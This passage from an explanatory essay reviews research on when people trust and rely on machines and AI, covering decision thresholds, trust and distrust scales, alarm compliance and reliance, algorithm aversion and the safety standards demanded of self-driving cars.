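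Guo and colleagues also define "over-reliance" unusually, as a level of reliance above the appropriate one. Most studies use the term for accepting an output that turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this usual definition leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet researchers who count errors often find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong recommendations.

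Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. If that holds more widely, showing people which outputs are doubtful will often achieve more than trying to raise or lower their overall trust.

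In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by consulting both, and almost everyone would have done better by always following the AI. Telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting words with a heatmap did. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, and no fixed rule, such as a single threshold, connected the two kinds of answer.

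These figures probably overstate how much people could improve. The main analysis treats the experiment's own data as the full truth about when the AI is right, which gives the imaginary decision-maker some hindsight. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate. Even so, a real person would struggle to match a decision-maker who knows the exact odds.

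### What the formula leaves out

The hardest number to find is usually p, the probability that trust will prove justified. Coleman observed this about bankers, and Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg class trust between people as a decision under uncertainty rather than risk because nobody knows the probability that the other person will reciprocate. We can estimate p from a machine's record, but a short record is weak evidence. A pump controller that is right 92 times in 100 will make 20 good settings in a row about one time in five, so an operator who needs 95 right in 100 could easily mistake it for one that meets that standard.

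One response is to work with a range. *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception* assumes people perceive even a known probability as an interval, and uses a model that weights the interval's best and worst ends. If an operator thinks the controller's competence is between 0.85 and 0.97 and the threshold is 0.9, weighting the ends equally gives 0.91, so the operator accepts. A cautious operator who puts three-quarters of the weight on the lower end gets 0.88 and rejects. Both have the same evidence and face the same costs, and the formula alone doesn't determine which of them is right.

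Very large losses make p even harder to establish. If accepting a wrong output costs €1,000,000 and rejecting a right one costs €10, the threshold is 0.99999. To be 95% confident that a machine meets it, someone would have to observe about 300,000 outputs without an error, and few users will ever have such a record.

Averages can also mislead when one loss would be ruinous. Over thousands of pump settings, a dairy's average loss will be close to the expected one, but a bank that fails after one bad loan has no later loans to average the loss over. Snijders and Keren's version of the rule can allow for this because it uses the value of each outcome to the person instead of the sum of money. If losing £200,000 would close a small bank, its manager might count that as equivalent to losing £1,000,000. With the same £10,000 to gain, the required probability of repayment rises from 0.95 to 0.99.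 Wisniewski and colleagues add that people do not always weigh whole distributions of outcomes. Two drivers with identical expectations may differ in whether they care most about the chance of arriving early or the chance of arriving late.

The losses also vary between cases. Underheated milk is worse than lost time, so a faster pump setting calls for a higher threshold than a slower one. A single figure for A does not reflect this difference.

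Somebody then has to put the losses on a common scale. A health worker who rejects a chatbot's answer may spend an hour travelling to ask a colleague, and one who accepts it may leave a child unvaccinated. Any threshold implies how much risk to the child is acceptable to save that hour, even if nobody has stated it. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original threshold model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values. It also warns against double counting, as when doctors define a disease by the harm it does and then count that harm again as a loss. Someone who counts a chatbot's answer as wrong only if it hurts a patient would make the same mistake by using the average harm of all bad advice, including the harmless kind, as the loss, because the probability of a wrong answer already reflects how often bad advice does harm.

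The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A dairy operator who considers only the work of setting the pump by hand would accept any controller, because customers bear the risk from underheated milk.

A more basic objection is that trust is often not a calculation. Furlong distinguishes trust based on estimated probabilities from trust as a shared norm, which people follow because others do. Furlong's example is the rule of giving way to traffic from the right. A driver at a junction cannot work out the best move alone, because it depends on what the other drivers expect. James makes a related objection to Coleman's model, in which people trust when the probability is high enough. The model takes that probability as given, so it explains little until someone explains where the probability comes from.

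These objections apply only weakly to a pump controller, because its record does not depend on what other dairies do. They matter much more for TCAS, where p depends partly on how many other crews trust the system. If captains each set their own threshold and some ignored TCAS, its instructions would become less reliable for everyone, including captains who had judged its equipment correctly.

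## Is there one threshold or several?

A single threshold between trust and distrust cannot describe an operator who thinks fairly well of a controller but would not leave it unsupervised. It also treats a machine's competence as one number, although an alarm that is right almost every time it stays silent can still be wrong almost every time it sounds. Many machines also do several jobs, some better than others.

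### Some trust, but not enough

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Steve Marsh tried to represent trust in a form that software could use. As Marsh explains in *Can We See It?*, he began with a scale from 0 to 1 but could find no place on it for distrust, which he saw as different from a small amount of trust. He settled on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative numbers represent distrust, positive numbers represent trust, and zero means a person has too little information to judge.

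On this scale, a person can have some trust in someone and still not rely on them. Reliance requires trust above what Marsh calls the cooperation threshold, which lies above zero and depends on the situation. In 2005 Marsh and his colleague Mark Dibben named the gap between zero and this threshold "untrust". Marsh's example is his partner, who trusts him to cook but would not let him operate on her brain. She doesn't distrust him, because she doesn't expect him to act against her interests, but she trusts him too little to let him perform brain surgery.

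Marsh's *And so, to Calculations* gives formulas for how much trust a person has and how much they need:

trust they have = utility × importance × general trust

trust they need = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Utility is what the person stands to gain, importance is how much they want the job done, and general trust comes from their past experience of the other party. Suppose a dairy operator's general trust in a pump controller is 0.8, the utility is 0.9 and the importance is 0.5, which gives 0.36 of trust. If the perceived risk is 0.3 and the perceived competence is 0.6, the operator needs 0.25 of trust to rely on the controller, and so will rely on it. If the risk doubles to 0.6, the operator needs 0.5, so 0.36 is too little and counts as untrust, even though the operator thinks no worse of the controller.

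Importance appears on both sides, so it cancels out. The operator relies on the controller whenever its perceived competence exceeds risk ÷ (utility × general trust), which is 0.42 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. Marsh's rule is therefore still a single cut-off for competence, and like the rule based on losses, it doesn't change when everything at stake grows in proportion. The numbers are less reliable than they look, because Marsh lets whoever builds the model decide how to estimate them.

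Marsh places Ronald Reagan's phrase "trust, but verify" in the middle zone, arguing that someone who has to verify does not have the trust they need. This zone resembles the range in which checking an output is worthwhile, although that range can extend above the threshold.

Marsh's distinction also separates doubts about skill from doubts about motives. Hardly anyone distrusts a pump controller in his sense of the word, because it has no intentions. An operator who rejects one only "untrusts" it. The distinction is more useful for chatbots. One lawyer may refuse to use a chatbot on contracts because it makes too many errors, while another refuses because they suspect its maker of keeping the contracts. A more accurate chatbot might win over the first lawyer but would not reassure the second.

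### Can someone trust and distrust the same machine?

On a single scale from distrust to trust, someone who has never used a chatbot belongs at zero, but someone who has had many good and many bad experiences with one might also end up there. In 1998 the management researchers Lewicki, McAllister and Bies proposed measuring trust and distrust separately, each from low to high. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) explains that they separated the two because trust draws on hope, faith and confidence, whereas distrust draws on fear, scepticism and cynicism, and a person who lacks hope is not necessarily afraid.

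Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, apply the idea to someone who uses a chatbot to write poems and find scientific references:

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Likes its poems and may rely on its references too | Uses it for poems but always checks its references |
| **Low trust** | Has never used a chatbot | Has had bad references from it, and avoids it or checks everything |

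They consider high trust combined with high distrust the best of the four, because this user knows what the chatbot does well and badly. But the example involves two tasks. Marsh's scale already allows a separate value for each situation, so a user could have a high score for poems and a low one for references. A second dimension is needed only if people both trust and distrust a machine for the same task. Scharowski and Perrig point out that attitudes can be ambivalent in this way. For example, smokers who are trying to quit both like and dislike cigarettes. A traveller might admire an assistant's skill at finding flights and also suspect that it favours airlines that pay its maker.

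Supporters of a single scale reply that treating trust and distrust as separate things adds little, because they are opposites. Scharowski and Perrig attribute this objection to Schoorman and colleagues, who also said that researchers claiming to study distrust had only reversed the wording of questions about trust.

Researchers can test this with the most widely used questionnaire on trust in machines, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven positive statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones. Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that they formed one scale.

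Scharowski and colleagues repeated the test for AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants then rated each machine from 1 to 7 on every statement.

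This time the correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. Noise in the questionnaire explains some of the gap from −1, but the usual correction for it only brings the figure to about −0.77. A statistical model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one, although it failed one of the researchers' own criteria for a good fit. Positive feelings while watching were more closely related to trust (0.41) than to distrust (−0.17). Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers report separate scores for trust and distrust.

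The average ratings look more like a single scale, because the machine's performance moved trust and distrust by almost the same amount in opposite directions. Participants who saw the bad chatbot rated their trust 2.57 points lower than those who saw the good one, and their distrust 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. The videos also gave participants little reason for mixed feelings about any one machine.

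The wording of the questionnaire may explain why the answers formed two groups. All the distrust statements are negative, so someone who carelessly ticks the same number throughout can end up agreeing with both the trust and the distrust statements. Scharowski and Perrig cite evidence that a questionnaire can appear to measure two things instead of one even if just 10% of people answer carelessly. Answers to a well-known questionnaire on software usability split the same way, and researchers advised treating it as one scale because they saw no theoretical reason for two. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could account for their result, though they think there is a stronger theoretical case for separating trust from distrust.

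Replications with the same questionnaire cannot settle whether trust and distrust need separate scales. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) cites a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues that found two factors, but that study also used Jian's statements. A better test, which Scharowski and colleagues suggest for future work, is whether trust and distrust have different effects on behavior. A second scale would be justified if people's distrust scores helped predict whether they relied on a machine, even after accounting for their trust scores.

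If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, people might have two thresholds for relying on a machine: trust must be high enough and distrust low enough. More proof of competence would not persuade someone who trusted the machine enough but also distrusted it too much. For a single task and a machine without plausible motives, the present evidence gives little reason to add a second threshold.

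### When an alarm sounds and when it stays silent

Alarms give a firmer reason to use more than one threshold. An alarm can be wrong when it sounds or when it is silent, so the engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on one. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means taking no action while it is silent. Since "reliance" usually means acting on any output, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

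Suppose a dairy has an alarm that warns of underheated milk. One batch in 1,000 is underheated. The alarm catches 99% of these batches but also sounds for 5% of the good ones. In 100,000 batches, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | All batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underheated batches** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **Good batches** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Share of outputs that are right** | 1.9% | 99.999% | 95.0% |

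The alarm classifies 95% of batches correctly, but only 1.9% of its warnings are true. Good batches outnumber underheated ones by 999 to 1, so false alarms on even a small percentage of good batches far outnumber the true alarms. The proportion of cases in which the event occurs is called the base rate, and the lower it is, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Responding to these alarms can still save money. Suppose a needless response costs €10, and missing an underheated batch costs €990 more than catching it. The dairy should then act on any alarm whose chance of being correct is above 10/(10 + 990), or 1%, and these alarms exceed that threshold. Responding to every alarm costs €49,950 in needless responses plus €990 for the one missed batch, or €50,940 in all. Ignoring them all means missing 100 underheated batches, which costs €99,000. If missing a batch cost only €400 more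 than catching it, however, the threshold would be 2.4% and ignoring the alarms would cost less.

For silence, the losses are reversed. An operator who trusts a silence that is wrong loses €990, and one who acts despite a silence that is right loses €10, so the threshold is 99%. If these are the only losses, the thresholds for alarms and silences always add up to 100%. An operator who required both to be right at least half the time would ignore every alarm.

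### The cry-wolf effect

People who receive many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In the dairy, false alarms outnumber true ones by about 50 to 1, so an operator who answers 20 alarms has about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong every time. Because a missed batch costs €990, ignoring the next alarm would be misplaced distrust, even if it is a natural reaction.

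Real alarms can have similar problems. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that well over half the alerts from some systems that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft may be false. Designers typically make such systems sensitive because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. When dangerous events are rare, this sensitivity produces many more false alarms.

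Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance on silence. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials that counted. One group had no help, a second had a spoken alarm that was always right, and two more had alarms that were right 60% of the time. One of these 60% alarms caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

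The two poor alarms had the same overall competence, but the first was right 56% of the time when it sounded and always right when it was silent. These figures were reversed for the second. A student who judged an alarm's sounding and its silence separately would have double-checked the first alarm when it sounded and the second when it was silent.

Students with the second alarm behaved much like this. When it sounded, they reported the failure in an average of 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they were evidently watching the gauge while the alarm was silent. The misses had reduced their reliance on silence without affecting their compliance.

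Students with the first alarm took 1.69 seconds to report a failure after a true alarm, longer than students with no alarm, presumably because they stopped to check the gauge. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. More surprisingly, they controlled the joystick poorly even before any alarm had sounded, although the alarm never missed a failure and so they had no reason to look at the gauge while it was silent. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the students whose alarm missed failures and between about 100 and 130 for the other two groups. The gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the false alarms had evidently reduced students' reliance on the alarm's silence as well as their compliance with its warnings.

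In Rice's 2009 experiment, participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with help from an automated aid, which was right between 55% and 100% of the time and was prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms greatly reduced compliance with the aid's alarms and slightly reduced reliance on its silence. Misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. The two experiments found the same main effects but differed on whether misses also reduce compliance.

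Eye movements support the main distinction. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone and searched the ground. With an alarm that missed faults, participants looked away from the ground search more, while with one that gave false alarms, they were slower to look at the instruments when it sounded.

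Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but this depends partly on how extreme their alarms were. Wickens and Colcombe compared two less lopsided versions of an alert that warned student pilots about nearby aircraft. Both versions were right 75% of the time, but one produced ten false alarms and ten misses, and the other 16 false alarms and four misses. With the second version, pilots complied less, but they distinguished real conflicts more accurately and flew better. Its alerts were only slightly less likely to be right (72%, compared with 78% for the first version), and its silences were more likely to be right (82%, compared with 71%). The pilots seem to have gained more from the better silences than they lost from the extra false alarms.

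People may also lose confidence more quickly in silence than in alarms. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that compliance with alarms fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. This difference makes sense for someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm and therefore demands that silence be much more reliable. Alternatively, people may simply dislike being the one who failed to act.

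### One machine, several jobs

A person can also trust some of a machine's functions more than others. Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for how much a person's trust distinguishes between functions. An operator with high functional specificity judges each function on its own record instead of judging the machine as a whole.

The threshold should often differ between functions because errors in some cost more than errors in others. Suppose the dairy's controller sets the pump rate and operates a valve that sends cool milk back through the heater. A skilled operator should require the pump rate to be right at least 95% of the time. If accepting a wrong valve decision costs €5,000 and rejecting a right one costs €20, the threshold for the valve is 5,000/5,020, or 99.6%. A controller that is right 98% of the time at both jobs should run the pump but not the valve.

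A single verdict would be wrong about one of the two. It can also cause misplaced trust, as when someone who likes a chatbot's poems then accepts its references. Such trust is one source of what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the loss from relying on a machine in the wrong cases.

Muir and Moray found that when one function of an automatic component in a simulated plant performed badly, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems.

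This pattern may be sensible, because functions of the same component often share parts. Suppose the dairy's pump and valve functions both depend on one thermometer. If the thermometer works, the controller sets the pump correctly 97% of the time and makes one valve error in 1,000 decisions. If it is faulty, these figures become 60% and 50 in 1,000. An operator who thinks there is a 2% chance that the thermometer is faulty should expect 96% of pump settings to be right, above the 95% threshold.

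Then the valve makes an error. Such an error is 50 times as likely when the thermometer is faulty, so by Bayes' theorem the chance of a faulty thermometer rises from 2% to about 51%. The operator should now expect only about 78% of pump settings to be right and should take over the pump as well, at least until someone tests the thermometer. If the valve had its own thermometer and shared nothing else with the pump, its error would give the operator no new reason to doubt the pump settings.

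Losing trust in an alarm's silence because of its false alarms is harder to justify. False alarms can be a sign of a poor sensor, which would probably miss events too. But they can also mean that the designer chose a sensitive setting, which is a reason to trust silence more. Dixon and colleagues told participants which errors to expect, so the participants had no good reason to doubt the silences.

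Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. False alarms are noisy and easier to notice than misses, so they may lead people to conclude that the whole system is prone to error. The frequent interruptions may also have disrupted the joystick task directly, or the students may have looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm more quickly. In the last two cases, the poor tracking would not show that distrust had spread. The researchers also caution that their results do not rule out a single process behind both compliance and reliance on silence.

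A chatbot's functions are harder to judge separately than a pump and a valve, because users cannot see which functions share a weakness. If a chatbot invents a scientific reference, users have reason to doubt its other references, and perhaps its quotations and dates, but they learn little about how well it corrects spelling.

Judging every function separately also requires a lot of evidence. A health worker who has checked 60 of a chatbot's answers across 12 topics has only five answers per topic, too few to judge any topic by. Pooling all 60 gives her a steadier estimate, but a misleading one if the topics differ greatly. She would do better to pool only topics where the chatbot is likely to go wrong for the same reason, such as the ages at which children can have different vaccines.

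## What standard do people hold machines to?

Few people calculate their possible losses when deciding how good a machine must be. Researchers have proposed that people compare the machine with themselves, expect it to be nearly perfect, or judge its errors more strictly than a person's. All three can be true at once, but they lead to different mistakes. People who compare a machine with themselves will make the wrong choice if they misjudge their own skill. Those who insist on perfection will reject almost every machine, even if they judge their own skill accurately.

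### Better than me?

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or do the work by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

Lee and Neville Moray reported in 1994 that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves. Lee's statistical model combined trust, self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator, and accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Some of that fit comes from the individual biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

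In simplified form, an operator uses an automatic controller when T − S > b, where T is trust, S is self-confidence on the same scale, and b is the operator's bias towards manual control. If an operator rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 6, the difference is 1, so the operator switches to automatic control with no bias but stays with manual control with a bias of 2.

Many operators seem biased toward manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators did before severe accidents in a simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when a fault disabled automatic control, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance made manual control difficult, and some kept manual control even as the plant headed for catastrophic failure. Effort does not explain this, because engaging the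 automation took no more keystrokes than entering a manual command.

Operators are right to compare a controller with themselves, because for simple tasks the right threshold is their own accuracy. But they may know their own accuracy no better than the controller's. Suppose a dairy operator sets the pump well 90 times in 100 but believes the figure is 97. After allowing for the labour that automation saves, the threshold should be 88 in 100, but this operator sets it at 95. If a bad setting costs €500, rejecting a controller that is right 94 times in 100 costs the dairy an average of €30 per setting. An operator who is right 97 times in 100 but believes the figure is 90 makes the opposite mistake and accepts controllers that are less accurate than the operator.

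In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. The researchers connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. If the effect holds here, the people with the most to gain from a competent machine also set their threshold for trusting it furthest above where it should be.

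Underrating the machine has the same effect as overrating oneself, because both shrink the difference between trust in the machine and self-confidence. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggests that either can make people wrongly believe they are better than the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that working with AI makes people overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others.

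A forecasting experiment suggests that a change in self-confidence is enough to change whether people choose a model over their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict business students' performance from their application data. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. In one study, all 206 participants had already seen how both performed. Some earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had a harder target. Participants with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67) and chose the model less often, although the two groups had about the same confidence in the model (2.84 and 2.73).

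### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, and later Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann, argued that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's error surprises them more than a colleague's and weighs more heavily. Lee and See cite a finding of Dzindolet's that fits this idea. People said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but in practice they were more likely to neglect the automated ones.

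People who "expect perfection" from a machine may be predicting that it will hardly ever err. This is an estimate of its competence, and it makes them trust the machine at first. They may instead be demanding that it hardly ever err, which sets a very high threshold and makes them distrust it from the start.

*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, found that the women interviewed were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI system, because they considered it human to make mistakes. Most thought that healthcare technology should not make mistakes at all, and they questioned why anyone would introduce an AI system that did.

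Dietvorst and colleagues measured these expectations in another task, in which participants estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before seeing any results, participants expected the statistical model to get 30.4 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6.0. They also expected to get 16.7 right themselves, when people managed only 2.2. Relative to actual performance, they overestimated people even more than the model, so it isn't only machines that people expect too much of.

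High expectations also don't explain why many participants then bet on the human. Someone who wanted a perfect forecast should have chosen the source that seemed more likely to give one, and participants in every group thought that was the model. Yet among those who expected more perfect answers from the model than from themselves, only 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, and only 55% if they had. A demand for perfection could still have played a part if participants applied it only to the model.

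### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their pay, some saw a model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Participants were shown the right answer for each forecast.

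Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts). They were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own results did not reliably reduce their confidence in themselves, even though their errors were larger than the model's.

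The same pattern appeared in the airline task, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when participants chose between the model and a stranger. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model and a person perform saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these participants were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform.

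Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moved toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

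| Task | Participants | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" | Weight on advice "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting the chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

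The two sets of findings are compatible, as Logg and colleagues point out. Their participants had no information about how well the algorithm performed. In Dietvorst's studies, people without that information also preferred the model or were indifferent. The aversion appeared among participants who had watched the model make errors. Dietvorst's 2015 paper does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although many studies cite it as proof that they do.

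Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. Using the airline task, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% of a second group chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

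Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The professionals may have set their threshold for trust by their confidence in their own judgment, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

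Even people who favour an algorithm's advice may rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people, while the human advice came from one. Ideally, they would have adopted the algorithm's estimate almost entirely and moved halfway from their own estimate towards the single person's. They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the ideal weight for it than for the person.

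*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 163 studies of 82,078 people and argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

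MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) treats competence as only part of the standard. It gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for detecting skin cancer, because they feel that a medical decision requires someone to understand their circumstances. Some of them may doubt the system's competence because they suspect that its average accuracy doesn't apply to an unusual case like theirs, and evidence from similar patients could address that doubt. Others may want a person to acknowledge them as an individual, which greater accuracy wouldn't provide.

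Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed experiments on 76,142 consumers and found a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The two reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to machines with a body, while the other review found more appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how people will respond to a particular robot.

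People also weigh things other than accuracy. In the experiments described in *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, consumers often preferred to let an algorithm decide. They responded more to whether the algorithm or the human cost them less than to which was more accurate, and they tended to stay with the default.

### A stricter standard than for people

People who prefer a human to a machine may be applying a stricter threshold to the machine, or they may think the human is better. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking people directly how many errors they would accept from each.

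*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of staff at a hospital in Copenhagen. The radiology department had just begun to use an AI system that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and it misclassified the first patient. The team noticed how sceptical they became and wondered how many mistakes they should allow. At a morning conference, they asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators what error rate was acceptable for human readers diagnosing knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate was acceptable for AI. The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

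The system's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, and human readers in a controlled study had differed from experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The staff were therefore asking AI to make about half as many errors as their system or human readers actually made. The system would have narrowly missed their standard for humans and missed their standard for AI by a wide margin.

The poll was informal and only 45 people answered. The researchers excluded one who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. Everyone answered the question about humans first, so some may have treated that answer as a ceiling for the second. The staff had also just watched the system fail, which may have affected their answers.

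Larger surveys also show high demands, though not always a double standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, from 2021, 64.1% of respondents said that AI for disease screening would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. The standard may be stricter for the second use because an aid that is no better than the specialist has less to offer, even though the specialist is there to catch its errors. Surgeons in Germany were more divided in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey. Of these, 24% wanted screening systems to equal the average experienced specialist, 23% wanted them to do better than that, and 18% wanted them to surpass specialists with more than 15 years' experience.

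The way researchers ask the question may affect the answer. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, published in January 2026, used conjoint analysis. Patients with an eye disease ranked options that differed in error rate, speed, who made the decision and whether anyone checked it, and the researchers worked out how much each feature influenced the rankings. The error rate and the presence of a checker mattered most, and whether a human or an AI system made the decision mattered little. Yet several patients commented that nobody should use AI for this at all. People who object to AI in principle may accept it when they have to trade that objection against accuracy.

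Research on self-driving cars shows the strongest demand for extra safety. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, traced such demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. A driver who thinks they crash half as often as the average person needs a car twice as safe as average to match the safety they believe they already have. That driver may hold cars and people to the same standard and be wrong only about their own driving.

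### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, estimated what a very high standard for self-driving cars would cost in lives. Their model combines how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve, how quickly people adopt them, and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures they examined:

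| | Introduce the cars early | Wait until they are nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of introduction** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety at introduction** | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| **Year they account for 80% of miles driven** | 2060 | 2070 |
| **American lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting results in 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, or about 10,000 a year. For scale, road crashes killed some 37,000 Americans in 2016. Early introduction saved more lives than waiting in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them.

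The 10% safety advantage saves relatively few lives by itself. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of deaths expected without self-driving cars, multiplied by those cars' share of traffic and by how much safer they are. With 40,000 expected deaths, self-driving cars save 400 people if they do a tenth of the driving and are 10% safer, and 18,000 if they do half the driving and are 90% safer. Introducing them early helps mainly because the slow replacement of ordinary cars starts sooner.

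Earlier sales also speed up improvement, because cars in the model become safer as they drive more miles. Cars introduced in 2020 become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, only five years before the delayed cars go on sale. Most of the extra deaths from waiting in this example therefore come from later adoption. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly with test fleets and simulations, a strict standard would delay sales by fewer years and cause fewer extra deaths.

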